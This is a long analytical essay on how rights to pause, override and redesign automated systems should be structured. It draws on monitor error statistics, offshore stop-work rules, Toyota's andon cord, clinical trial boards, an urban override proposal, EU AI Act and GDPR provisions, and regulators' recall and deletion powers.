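Giving everyone present the right to stop a system has a statistical drawback. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can launch a project alone. Everyone wants what is best for all, but each person's estimate of the project's value contains some random error. Because one person is enough to launch the project, the member who overrates it most tends to decide for the group.

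If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the model, the chance of a mistaken launch is already about 50% with four people and a moderately harmful project.

The same reasoning applies when any one member of a group can block a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. A monitor with a stop control can do the same, since the system runs only as long as no monitor stops it.

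Suppose ten monitors, judging independently, watch a system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to stop it on a night when it is working properly. If any one monitor can stop the system, the chance of a wrongful stop that night is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Requiring two to agree cuts that chance to about 9%, but also makes the monitors less likely to stop the system when there is a real fault. If each monitor detects a real fault 30% of the time, the chance of a stop on a faulty night falls from 97% to 85%.

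| Monitors who must agree | Chance of stopping a sound system | Chance of stopping a faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 97% |
| Two | 9% | 85% |
| Three | 1% | 62% |

Whether to require a second signature depends on how common faults are and how much harm they do. If the system is faulty on 10 nights in 1,000, requiring two monitors to agree avoids about 312 needless stops and misses about 1.2 more faults. This is worthwhile unless a missed fault is more than about 260 times as bad as a needless stop. A missed fault is probably not that much worse in a benefit program, but it could easily be with a machine that might kill someone, where a needless stop loses a minute's work.

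These figures assume that the monitors make mistakes independently, but people who share a screen, a training course and a manager rarely do. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful stop would be 5% and the chance of detection 30%, the same as for a single monitor, no matter how many had to agree.

In most real cases, monitors' errors are partly shared and partly independent. Suppose a bad sensor misleads all ten monitors on 4% of the nights when the system is sound, and each monitor otherwise errs independently about 1% of the time, so that each is still wrong on about 5% of sound nights. If any one monitor can stop the system, it will be stopped wrongly on about 14% of those nights. If two must agree, the figure falls to about 4%. Requiring more than two hardly helps, because all ten would agree to stop the system when the sensor failed. A second monitor is therefore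 most useful if she has a different source of information.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should act alone less often, for instance by deferring to existing institutions or taking a vote. They concede that the historical support for their advice is mixed, because much progress began with people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret files on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses that concession to argue against them. They reply that people may remember successes more easily than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made independent action rarer than it should have been.

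That pressure exists in many workplaces. Staff at two Australian agencies assumed for more than a year that their automated cancellations were lawful. Where monitors object too slowly, requiring a second signature could make the problem worse.

People can also correct for the curse by themselves. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues against treating the curse as a flaw of collective action that afflicts any kind of agent. A monitor who is alone in wanting to stop a system should ask what the other nine know. She has a reason to hesitate if they have seen the same evidence and are content, but she can infer nothing from their silence if they are asleep or looking at something else.

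The unilateralist's curse matters least when the danger is obvious. Hardly anyone would mistake a parked car for one rolling onto a fire hose, so everyone on the street can be allowed to stop it without causing many false alarms. A fault that shows up only as a pattern in thousands of benefit claims is much easier to imagine or misread, and it usually leaves time to ask a colleague. A mistaken stop also does less harm when it is easy to undo, which is one reason for operators to set the rules for pausing and restarting a system in advance.

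## What a right to pause should require

Before giving anyone a right to pause a system, an operator has to decide who may use that right and on what evidence, what the system does while paused, how long the pause lasts, who may restart the system, and how to protect the person who paused it. Most of the answers follow from the reasons a pause is easier to justify than any other intervention.

### Why a pause needs the least justification

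A monitor only has to know that something is probably wrong to pause a system, but redesigning it would also require her to know the cause, the remedy and often what the system ought to be for. An evaluator who doesn't know how to fix the benefit program may still know enough to say that it should not run tonight.

A pause also doesn't change the operator's policy. If the duty officer stops the benefit program for a night, the agency's scoring rule and fraud target are the same in the morning, and the head of operations can still conclude that the duty officer was wrong. The people responsible for the program still make the decision, a few hours later and with more information.

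These advantages shrink when stopping does harm. If the benefit program only suspends payments, pausing it for a night lets some people who don't qualify keep their money. But if it also issues the payments, no family gets anything that night.

The operator therefore needs a fallback state, a tested condition that the system enters when someone pauses it. Switching the system off is often a poor fallback. The Cruise car that stopped on top of a San Francisco fire hose, for example, was still in the way. A sensible fallback for the benefit program would be to keep paying everyone and queue flagged claims for staff, though the agency would still lose money on ineligible claims every day the pause lasted.

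### How likely a fault has to be

Suppose a system develops a fault on 1 day in 100, and the person monitoring it catches 90% of faults but raises a false alarm on 5% of fault-free days. Over 10,000 days, she would raise the alarm on 90 of the 100 faulty days and 495 of the 9,900 fault-free ones, so only 90 of her 585 alarms, about 15%, would be correct.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a pause. If a pause costs $20,000 and prevents a loss of $500,000, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 4% (20,000 ÷ 500,000). Pausing on an alarm prevents an average loss of about $77,000. On a day without an alarm, the chance of a fault is far below 4%, so a pause would be a waste. A right to pause should therefore require some evidence, but much less than proof.

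The required probability rises with the cost of acting. In each of these cases, the intervention would prevent the same loss of $500,000.

| Intervention | Cost | Chance of a fault needed to justify it | Does one alarm (15%) justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | $20,000 | 4% | Yes |
| A pause that also delays people's payments | $100,000 | 20% | No |
| A redesign | $400,000 | 80% | No |

If a second, equally accurate monitor with a separate source of information also raised the alarm, the chance of a fault would rise to about 77%. That would justify the expensive pause but still not the redesign.

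A monitor's expertise doesn't include weighing these costs, so the operator, or whoever oversees it, should set the threshold for pausing in advance and let the monitor judge whether the evidence meets it.

The calculation assumes that someone finds and fixes the fault while the system is stopped. If the system resumes with the same bad data, the pause has only postponed the loss. A pause should therefore start an investigation.

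A pause should also expire by default, and anyone who wants to extend it should have to give a new reason, because a fault becomes less likely when an investigation finds nothing. Suppose that each further day of the pause costs $20,000 and that a day of checks would expose four out of five real faults. The checks would miss 18 of the 90 real faults behind the 585 alarms, and they would find nothing in the 495 false alarms. If the first day's checks find nothing, the chance of a fault is therefore 18 in 513, or about 3.5%. That is below the 4% threshold, so the system should resume unless somebody has new evidence.

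The decision to restart the system should belong to a named person, who must review the duty officer's evidence and record why it no longer justifies the pause. If only the duty officer could restart the system, she could turn a pause into a withdrawal by doing nothing. If a manager could restart it at will, he could make her pause pointless.

A monitor who follows the 4% rule will make the right decision each time she pauses, even though about 85% of her pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. If her managers punish her for those, she will soon learn to wait until she is certain. A right to pause should therefore protect her when a pause proves unnecessary, as long as it was reasonable given what she could see at the time, but it needn't protect someone who stops a system to win an argument.

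### Stop-work authority offshore

Workers on American offshore oil and gas platforms already have much of this protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, each operator's procedures must give all personnel, including contractors, the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Workers may also decline a task for the same reason. The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

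Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. In Hohfeld's terms, the worker who gives the notice has a power, since a junior deckhand's notice creates a duty even for people who outrank him. The rule gives this power to everyone who works on the facility, including people whose jobs involve no monitoring or inspection.

The person in charge of the job must then ensure that it stops in an orderly and safe way, which matters when a crew has a load hanging from a crane. Work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger has passed or never existed. The operator must make sure everyone always knows who that person is. If several facilities are working together, one person must have that authority over all of them.

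The rules set no maximum length for a stoppage, which lasts until that person finds no imminent danger. This is reasonable on a platform, where people can usually check whether a gas leak has ended and the operator loses money every hour it waits. It would work less well for the benefit program, because a hidden pattern in the data is harder to rule out.

The weak point is the restart. The operator designates the person who decides when work resumes, and the worker who stopped the job has no vote. No outsider has to review the decision. It must be put in writing "as soon as practicable", so the explanation may come after the drilling has resumed.

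The protection against reprisal also relies heavily on the operator. The procedures must let people stop work "without fear of reprisal", and the operator must train new personnel in them. If a company's safety program breaks the rules, the regulator can cite or fine the company or start proceedings to disqualify it from operating, but the listed penalties don't include giving a worker her job back.

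The regulator can also halt operations itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *When may the Regional Supervisor direct an SOO or SOP?* lets a regional official direct a suspension when an operator has failed to comply with a law, an order or the terms of its permit. The official can therefore stop a job over an expired permit even when there is no imminent danger, which a worker can't do.

### The cord at Toyota

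Toyota's factories are famous for the cord that any worker can pull to report a problem on the assembly line. Toyota UK's *Andon*, a guide named after the signboard that the cord lights up, states that an alert automatically halts production. When a reader pointed out that another Toyota plant described it differently, the company replied that the line stops only if nobody can resolve the problem in time.

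Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), drawing on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, describes what happens when a worker pulls the cord. An alarm sounds and a yellow light comes on, but the line keeps moving. A team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to reach the worker and help fix the problem before the line reaches the "fixed position", the end of one work cycle. If they fix it in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops; otherwise, it stops at the fixed position.

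Even then, only one segment stops. Small stocks of cars between the segments, enough for about ten minutes of work at most, keep the others supplied. Stopping at the end of a cycle also avoids interrupting workers elsewhere on the segment halfway through a task, which could cause new defects. Restarting is difficult because everyone has to synchronize their work again.

Toyota therefore separates the call for help from the stoppage, and there are far more calls than stoppages. *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007), gives a figure of 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Gemba Academy, a training company, gives 5,000 a day for Toyota's Kentucky factory. These figures are too far apart to be the same count in the same period, and neither source counts stoppages. But most of the 5,000 pulls can't have stopped production for a minute each, because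 the stoppages would have added up to 83 hours a day at a factory that was building 2,000 vehicles a day.

This arrangement avoids much of the false-alarm problem. Toyota can give everyone the cord, and let them pull it on slight evidence, because a mistaken pull usually takes only half a minute of a team leader's time. The team leader looks at the car, and the expensive stoppage happens only if a problem remains after this second check.

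A plant that gives workers a cord to stop the line does have to pay for team leaders to respond when someone pulls it. Lean Blog (2012) reported an average of one team leader for every eight workers at a plant its author visited. The cord is of little use if nobody responds. Lean Blog describes a hospital that sets up a "stop the line" procedure for patient safety but sends the calls to an e-mail inbox, or to a telephone that sometimes goes to voicemail.

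Workers also have to be willing to pull the cord. Schifferes found that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week, and he attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker gave Lean Blog a more complicated account, in which Ford created team leaders to answer the calls, but its finance department then told the plant that it would be compared with a sister plant that had none and that the role might not survive. Two plants in one news report are weak evidence about what makes workers speak up, but a thousandfold difference is hard to explain by fewer defects at Ford.

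Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains a worker's reluctance to stop the line. If she pulls the cord, her station number lights up and a supervisor walks over, whereas if she lets a doubtful part go by, she still goes home on time and somebody else finds the defect. Whether she pulls the cord again depends on how the supervisor behaves after she has been wrong, perhaps twice in a row. A rule against reprisals can forbid him to punish her, but it can't stop him from showing irritation.

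The benefit agency could copy the fixed-position stop. Its program scores claims overnight and sends letters in the morning. If the duty officer called for a pause, the program could finish scoring but hold the suspensions and letters for two hours while a senior colleague looked at them. If nobody came, they would stay on hold. Letting the process continue before stopping would be unacceptable where harm is seconds away, as with a robot arm pressing on a worker, and there the button should stop the machine at once.

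### Trial monitoring boards

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial). Patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting which treatment, but the board can compare the groups while the trial is running and recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop it. The evidence arrives over months, so the board has to decide when there is enough of it.

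The sponsor makes the decision, so the people with the best view of the results have no authority to act on them, although sponsors usually follow their advice. A sponsor that continued a trial after a warning about unexpected deaths would have to justify that decision to regulators and ethics committees, whereas nobody had to justify ignoring the legal advice against Robodebt.

Boards follow strict rules about evidence because they look at the results more than once. Suppose that a new drug works no better than the old one. A single statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If the board runs that test at five evenly spaced points and stops the trial at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. (Five unrelated experiments would give 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The figure is lower for a trial because each look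 includes all the earlier data.)

Stopping boundaries bring the total chance back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under the statistician Stuart Pocock's method, a result has to reach roughly the 1.6% level at any of the five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts at about 0.0005% and relaxes to about 4% by the last look. Boards treat these boundaries as guides and also weigh side effects and results from other trials. They often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

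That standard would be too strict for an ordinary pause. Stopping a trial early is closer to withdrawal. It is usually permanent, because doctors can't easily resume the comparison once they know which drug looked better, and later patients lose a reliable answer. A board needs less evidence to recommend that the sponsor stop enrolling patients for a few weeks while it examines a worrying case.

The problem of repeated looks applies to every monitor, though. If the duty officer examines fresh data every night and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, she will raise about 18 false alarms in a year even if the system has no faults. The agency can tolerate 18 short delays to its letters, but if each false alarm stopped all payments for a night, it would have to ask her for stronger evidence or give her a milder way to pause.

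### Mushkani's Right-to-Override

Offshore workers, Toyota's workers and trial boards all act inside an organisation or at its invitation. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a way for residents to interrupt the automated systems that run a city's electricity, public buildings and traffic signals. Mushkani calls these interruptions overrides, but in all three cases they are pauses during which a tested fallback replaces the usual software.

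| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | Duty engineers | An immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | A designated municipal controller | A measure of equity, accessibility or service quality passes its threshold | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | A standing board with community representatives | Effects that are material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

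Longer pauses require a decision from people further removed from the control room. Any resident may request a pause, but only the controller or the board can order one at the two higher levels. The engineers may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. The city must publish a notice and a later report for every pause, and a 30-day hold also requires a plan for reducing the harm.

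Four measures can trigger a pause. The most distinctive is a disparity ratio, which compares how much harm falls on a designated group with how much falls on everyone else, each relative to a baseline such as the electricity they need:

*D* = (group's harm ÷ group's baseline) ÷ (others' harm ÷ others' baseline)

The suggested threshold for *D* is 1.2. If disabled customers lose 12% of the electricity they need during a shortage while others lose 10%, *D* is 1.2 and the measure triggers. The other suggested triggers are a predicted hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, a group lacking access for 30 minutes in a day, and a service-quality score below a level each city sets.

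At each step, the software chooses its next action and calculates the measures. If every measure is within its bounds, the software takes the action. Otherwise it identifies which level applies, logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned, switches to the fallback for that level, starts a timer and opens a review. The electricity fallback rotates power cuts among neighbourhoods and exempts clinics and lifts. The traffic fallback runs the signals on a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle.

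Mushkani also offers a lemma that if the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below the threshold at every step, the ratio for the whole period must be too. The proof adds up the harm and the baselines over all the steps, which works if the two groups' needs rise and fall in proportion but can fail if they don't.

Suppose that in the evening the designated group needs 100 units of electricity and everyone else needs 10, and both lose half of what they need. At night the group needs 10 and the others need 100, and both lose a tenth. The ratio of the group's loss rate to the others' is 1 in each period. Over both periods, the group has lost 51 of 110 units and the others 15 of 110, so the overall ratio is 3.4, nearly three times the threshold. The guarantee therefore needs either an extra condition or a fallback that keeps a running total.

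Mushkani tested the proposal in three simulations.

| Simulation | Usual software | With the fallback | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity shortage: disparity ratio for protected customers | 5.61 | 0.69 | Other customers lost 62.3 megawatt-hours instead of 26.8 |
| Community centre on a cold day: hours of discomfort for older people | 2 | 0 | 77 kilowatt-hours, about 1% more energy |
| Traffic grid: median wait for pedestrians | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | 6 seconds more average delay for vehicles |

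The total shortage of electricity was the same with and without the fallback, so the fallback moved the cuts from one group to another. At a ratio of 0.69, other customers lost about 45% more of the electricity they needed than protected customers did. That may well be right, since the protected customers had medical or accessibility needs, but it is a judgement about who should bear a shortage, and applying it for 30 days comes close to a temporary redesign. The case for an easy right to pause assumes that pausing doesn't change policy, so someone with authority over the policy has to approve the fallback beforehand.

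All the data were synthetic. City staff and community organisations helped Mushkani choose the measures and rehearsed the procedure, but they supplied no operating records and endorsed none of the thresholds. In the electricity case, the usual software had a cost formula that disadvantaged the protected group from the start. The simulations estimate how much a fallback could help in that situation, but can't establish how common it is in a real city or how often the measures would trigger needlessly. Mushkani leaves field trials to future work.

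The proposal also includes few rules for restarting the system. The algorithm starts a timer but has no step for when it runs out, and the policy standard doesn't specify whether the board may impose consecutive 30-day holds. An operator could argue that the system resumes automatically, while a board could renew its hold every month and so withdraw the system without having to justify the withdrawal.

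### When a pause triggers automatically

The policy standard requires a controller's decision or a board resolution for the longer pauses, but the algorithm applies the fallback as soon as a measure passes its threshold. The software could therefore start a 30-day hold before the board met.

Machines that stop themselves are much older than software. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, whose family founded Toyota, developed a loom that stopped when a thread broke. The company still builds machines that detect a fault and stop, partly so that nobody has to watch them. The loom's owner had decided beforehand that a broken thread was a good enough reason to stop. The loom itself had no right to stop, and nobody exercised one when the thread broke.

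The same goes for an automatic pause in a city or a benefit agency. Whoever sets the threshold and is entitled to keep it in place exercises the right in advance. If the benefit agency adds a rule that halts the program when suspensions double, but can delete the rule whenever it likes, it is only controlling its own system, and observers have gained nothing they can insist on. If a civic board adopts the rule and the operator can't change it without the board's consent, the board has used a power over the operator, and an immunity protects its decision.

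Setting the threshold for a pause in advance makes the response faster, but nobody considers the particular case before the system stops. It also increases the number of checks, and so the chances of a false trigger. Mushkani's electricity simulation runs in 15-minute steps, or 96 a day. With one check per step and an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger each time, a system that was working properly would pause itself on about one day in eleven. Whoever sets the threshold should be accountable for those pauses, just as a monitor is for hers.

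A small change would remove the conflict in Mushkani's proposal. The software could apply the fallback for up to four hours, the same limit as for an engineer's stop, and alert the municipal controller at once. Any longer pause would need a decision from the controller, who would have to give reasons and be accountable for it. The city would also have to decide in advance what happens if the controller doesn't respond. Traffic signals can safely stay on a fixed timetable until morning, but a benefit program whose fallback holds back everyone's payments should not wait that long for a response.

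## What rights to override decisions and redesign systems should require

A pause leaves the next decision to the operator, whereas an override makes one decision in the operator's place. The duty officer only has to suspect that something is wrong to stop the benefit program for a night, but she has to know whether a family qualifies before she releases its payment.

Overrides can also harm the people whose claims are being decided. Suppose the program approves a claim, but the duty officer suspends it because the name reminds her of an old fraud case. Stopping a payment by mistake may leave a family unable to pay the rent, while releasing one by mistake loses the agency some money that it may get back. An override that hurts someone should therefore require better evidence than one that helps them, and the agency should give that person the reasons in writing.

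### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The benefit agency would be a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, from its online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The Act qualifies all these requirements with "as appropriate and proportionate".

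The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act does not define authority, and the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The agency could argue that it complies if the duty officer can release single payments but only the head of operations can use the stop control.

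Both articles impose duties on organisations without giving the overseer a right of her own. Her authority comes from her employer, which can move her to another job and appoint someone else who is qualified. The employer, as the system's deployer, must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The overseer can't order that suspension, but her report may matter legally, because an employer that has read it will struggle to claim that it had no reason for concern.

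None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented agency were in the EU, its duty officer might have to wait until then for the duties to apply.

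Other parts of the Act do apply in December 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists bans on certain practices, duties for providers of general-purpose models, and rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. Article 4, on AI literacy, comes closest to a rule about overseers. Until July, organisations had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge, and they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

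### The claimant's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already protects the person affected by an automated decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains that people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

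Where the exception is a contract or consent, *Rights of the data subject*, the GDPR chapter that contains Article 22, still requires the organisation to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a program refuses a bank customer a loan, she can therefore insist that somebody at the bank look at her case. This right is a claim. Like the benefit claimant's right of appeal, it covers only her own case and doesn't depend on watching the program.

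The customer's claim and the overseer's authority to change a decision are separate rights, but the claim does little for her if the person who reviews her case lacks that authority. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, cites European regulators' guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision.

A benefit claimant may be less protected than the bank customer. When a law authorises the automated decision, Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but doesn't list them. According to PANELFIT, the article requires human intervention at a minimum. The Irish regulator, describing all three exceptions together, writes only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

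An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the program recommends, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

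Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of a wider reform, but an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament settles its own. The existing text remains in force until Parliament and the member states agree.

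### Overseers who don't override

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Clerks could change a person's category but did so for fewer than one person in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the Polish program to illustrate the mistaken assumption that people who supervise a system can override it in practice. The clerks had too much work, too little training and no clear rules about when to disagree with the program. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

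A low rate of overrides doesn't by itself prove that oversight has failed, since nobody would need to override a program that was always right. The managers' behaviour is better evidence of failure than the override rate. To measure how well overseers catch errors, researchers have to know which recommendations are bad.

Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran such an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions, either without advice or with recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to avoid discrimination. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Interviews and workshops afterwards showed that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

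Participants made less biased decisions when the fair system advised them, though their own biases still had an effect. Changing the system therefore did more to reduce discrimination than having a professional check its advice. This is to be expected, because people who see one file at a time, as the duty officer does, rarely notice a pattern across thousands.

Medicine offers a more direct test, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, six written cases along with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received sound advice, even though all the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, but it suggests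 that employers can't rely on AI literacy alone to produce good overseers.

More explanation doesn't always help. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with recommendations from a machine-learning system. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Encouraging people to override more often would not solve the problem, because overseers make mistakes too. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. An overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 2% of the right ones. She corrects 30 decisions and spoils 19, so she improves the total by 11. If the provider then improves the program until only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, the same overseer corrects 6 and spoils about 20, and the agency would do better without her.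 She breaks even when the program's error rate, *e*, satisfies

0.6 × *e* = 0.02 × (1 − *e*)

which gives an error rate of about 3.2%. An operator can estimate an overseer's two rates by slipping cases with known answers into her queue.

### What an override needs besides permission

Gaube and colleagues list five parts of an overseer's capability to intervene: authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. The Polish clerks had formal authority, but their managers gave them good reasons to be unwilling to use it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that poor coordination could lead two designated overseers to each leave responsibility to the other.

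Their account requires both capability and feasibility. Whether an intervention is feasible depends on how often someone has to do it, how much time and effort it takes, and the consequences of delay. For example, a clerk who could correct any one profile may be unable to correct forty in one morning.

An override also needs a control that can change the system's result, which a stop button can't do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to distinguish people who can only stop a system from people who can change its result. They treat the automated process as a machine that sometimes queries a human. A query counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and stopping the machine doesn't count as an output.

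Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a program that plans a driving route. If it offers one route and the driver can only take it or leave it, there are no real queries, and they call this "trivial monitoring". If the program offers a fast route and a cheap one and the driver picks, there is one real query, at the end. If it repeatedly prompts her for when she is leaving, who is coming and what she has to carry, her answers shape the whole calculation, and it may recommend that she take the train instead.

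Trivial monitoring can still save lives, as a stop button on a robot arm does. But letting the duty officer reject the program's suspensions would give her very little control if the benefit agency sent every rejected claim back to the same program for another score. She needs to be able to replace the program's decision with her own.

More involvement makes a decision's outcome harder to predict, because each extra query adds paths the decision can take. The duty officer should therefore record why she changed a decision, so that the claimant, the auditor and a court can follow what happened.

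Her manager should be able to reverse an override, but only after reading the file and recording his own reason. Otherwise he could do what some Polish managers did, but less openly. The agency should also give her enough time to read the file and protect her from punishment for reasonable mistakes, as it should when she pauses the program.

### Why redesign needs more

A redesign lasts longer than a pause and usually costs more, so it needs stronger evidence of a fault. But even an evaluator who is certain that a fault exists may not know how to fix it.

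Suppose that 1,000 of the agency's families have moved house recently, of whom 800 still qualify for the benefit and 200 don't. The evaluator proves that the program suspends all 1,000. The agency could respond in several ways:

- It could remove addresses from the data. The 800 families would keep their payments, but so would the 200. The program might also go on detecting moves indirectly, for instance from a child's change of school.
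- It could have staff check every change of address. They would get most cases right, but someone would have to pay for 1,000 checks.
- It could write to the families and suspend only those who don't reply within a month. The 200 would receive another month's money, and some eligible families would miss the letter.

The evaluator can use tests to estimate how many families each option would affect, but choosing whether taxpayers, staff or families who miss their post should bear the burden is a decision about the program's goals.

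A redesign can also shift legal responsibility. Agent Liability EU, an online guide, explains that a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, with all of a provider's obligations. If the evaluator could impose a new scoring rule, the agency might end up with a provider's duties for a design it hadn't chosen. If the new rule harmed people, the agency would say the evaluator had picked it, although she has neither the agency's budget for compensation nor its duties to the families.

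These rules, which will take effect with the postponed duties, may discourage good redesigns as well as bad ones. A company can keep an older high-risk system outside the new requirements by leaving it alone, but the requirements apply once the company significantly changes the system's design. A company that discovers a moderate fault in 2028 may therefore have a reason not to fix it properly.

Gaube and colleagues assign redesigning a system and correcting its individual outputs to different people. In their hospital example, a radiologist changes one faulty report on a brain scan. A clinical lead can suspend the software for the type of case it gets wrong and report the problem to the vendor, while a governance committee can restrict it to certain patients. Developers watch for a gradual loss of accuracy and retrain the model. A compliance officer can require retraining based on patients'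 reports, but that doesn't mean she decides how the developers do it.

### Who can compel a redesign

Several public bodies already have the power to make an operator change or abandon an automated system.

| Who compels it | What they can require | Who designs the correction | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American vehicle-safety regulator | A recall to remedy a safety defect | The manufacturer | The regulator |
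| A court overseeing a settlement | What the parties agreed | Usually the defendant, within agreed limits | The other party, often with an independent reviewer |
| The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An end to an unlawful practice, and sometimes deletion of models | Nobody, if the model is simply deleted | The FTC |
| The EU's AI Office | Compliance with the AI Act, or withdrawal or recall | Usually the operator | The AI Office |

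In the United States, a manufacturer must remedy a safety defect in its vehicles free of charge, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. The remedy for a software defect is usually an update. Cruise, for example, recalled 950 driverless cars in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless operations, which took the cars off the road but did not fix their software.

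Tesla's recall of about two million cars the following month shows how much freedom a manufacturer keeps. NHTSA was concerned that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall and sent out an update with more warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

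A settlement can be more precise. In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing ads discriminated by sex, race and other characteristics. A settlement approved by a federal court required Meta to stop using one of its advertising tools and develop a way to reduce the disparities. If the department found the new system inadequate, it could resume litigation.

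In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets. By the end of that year, the mix of men and women who saw a housing ad had to be within 10% of the mix in the eligible audience for 91.7% of ads. For estimated race and ethnicity, the target was 81.0%. Meta's engineers built the system, and an independent reviewer checked the results. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

The FTC's orders to delete models are closer to withdrawal than redesign. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose app grouped people's photographs by face. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs and the models it had developed from users' photographs. In 2023 Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system had wrongly identified customers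 as likely shoplifters, agreed to delete its images and the models built from them, and to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

The FTC can order deletion without knowing how to repair the model. Deletion also stops a company from continuing to benefit from data it should never have used. But it destroys whatever was useful in the model, so it is better suited to a system built unlawfully than to one with a repairable fault.

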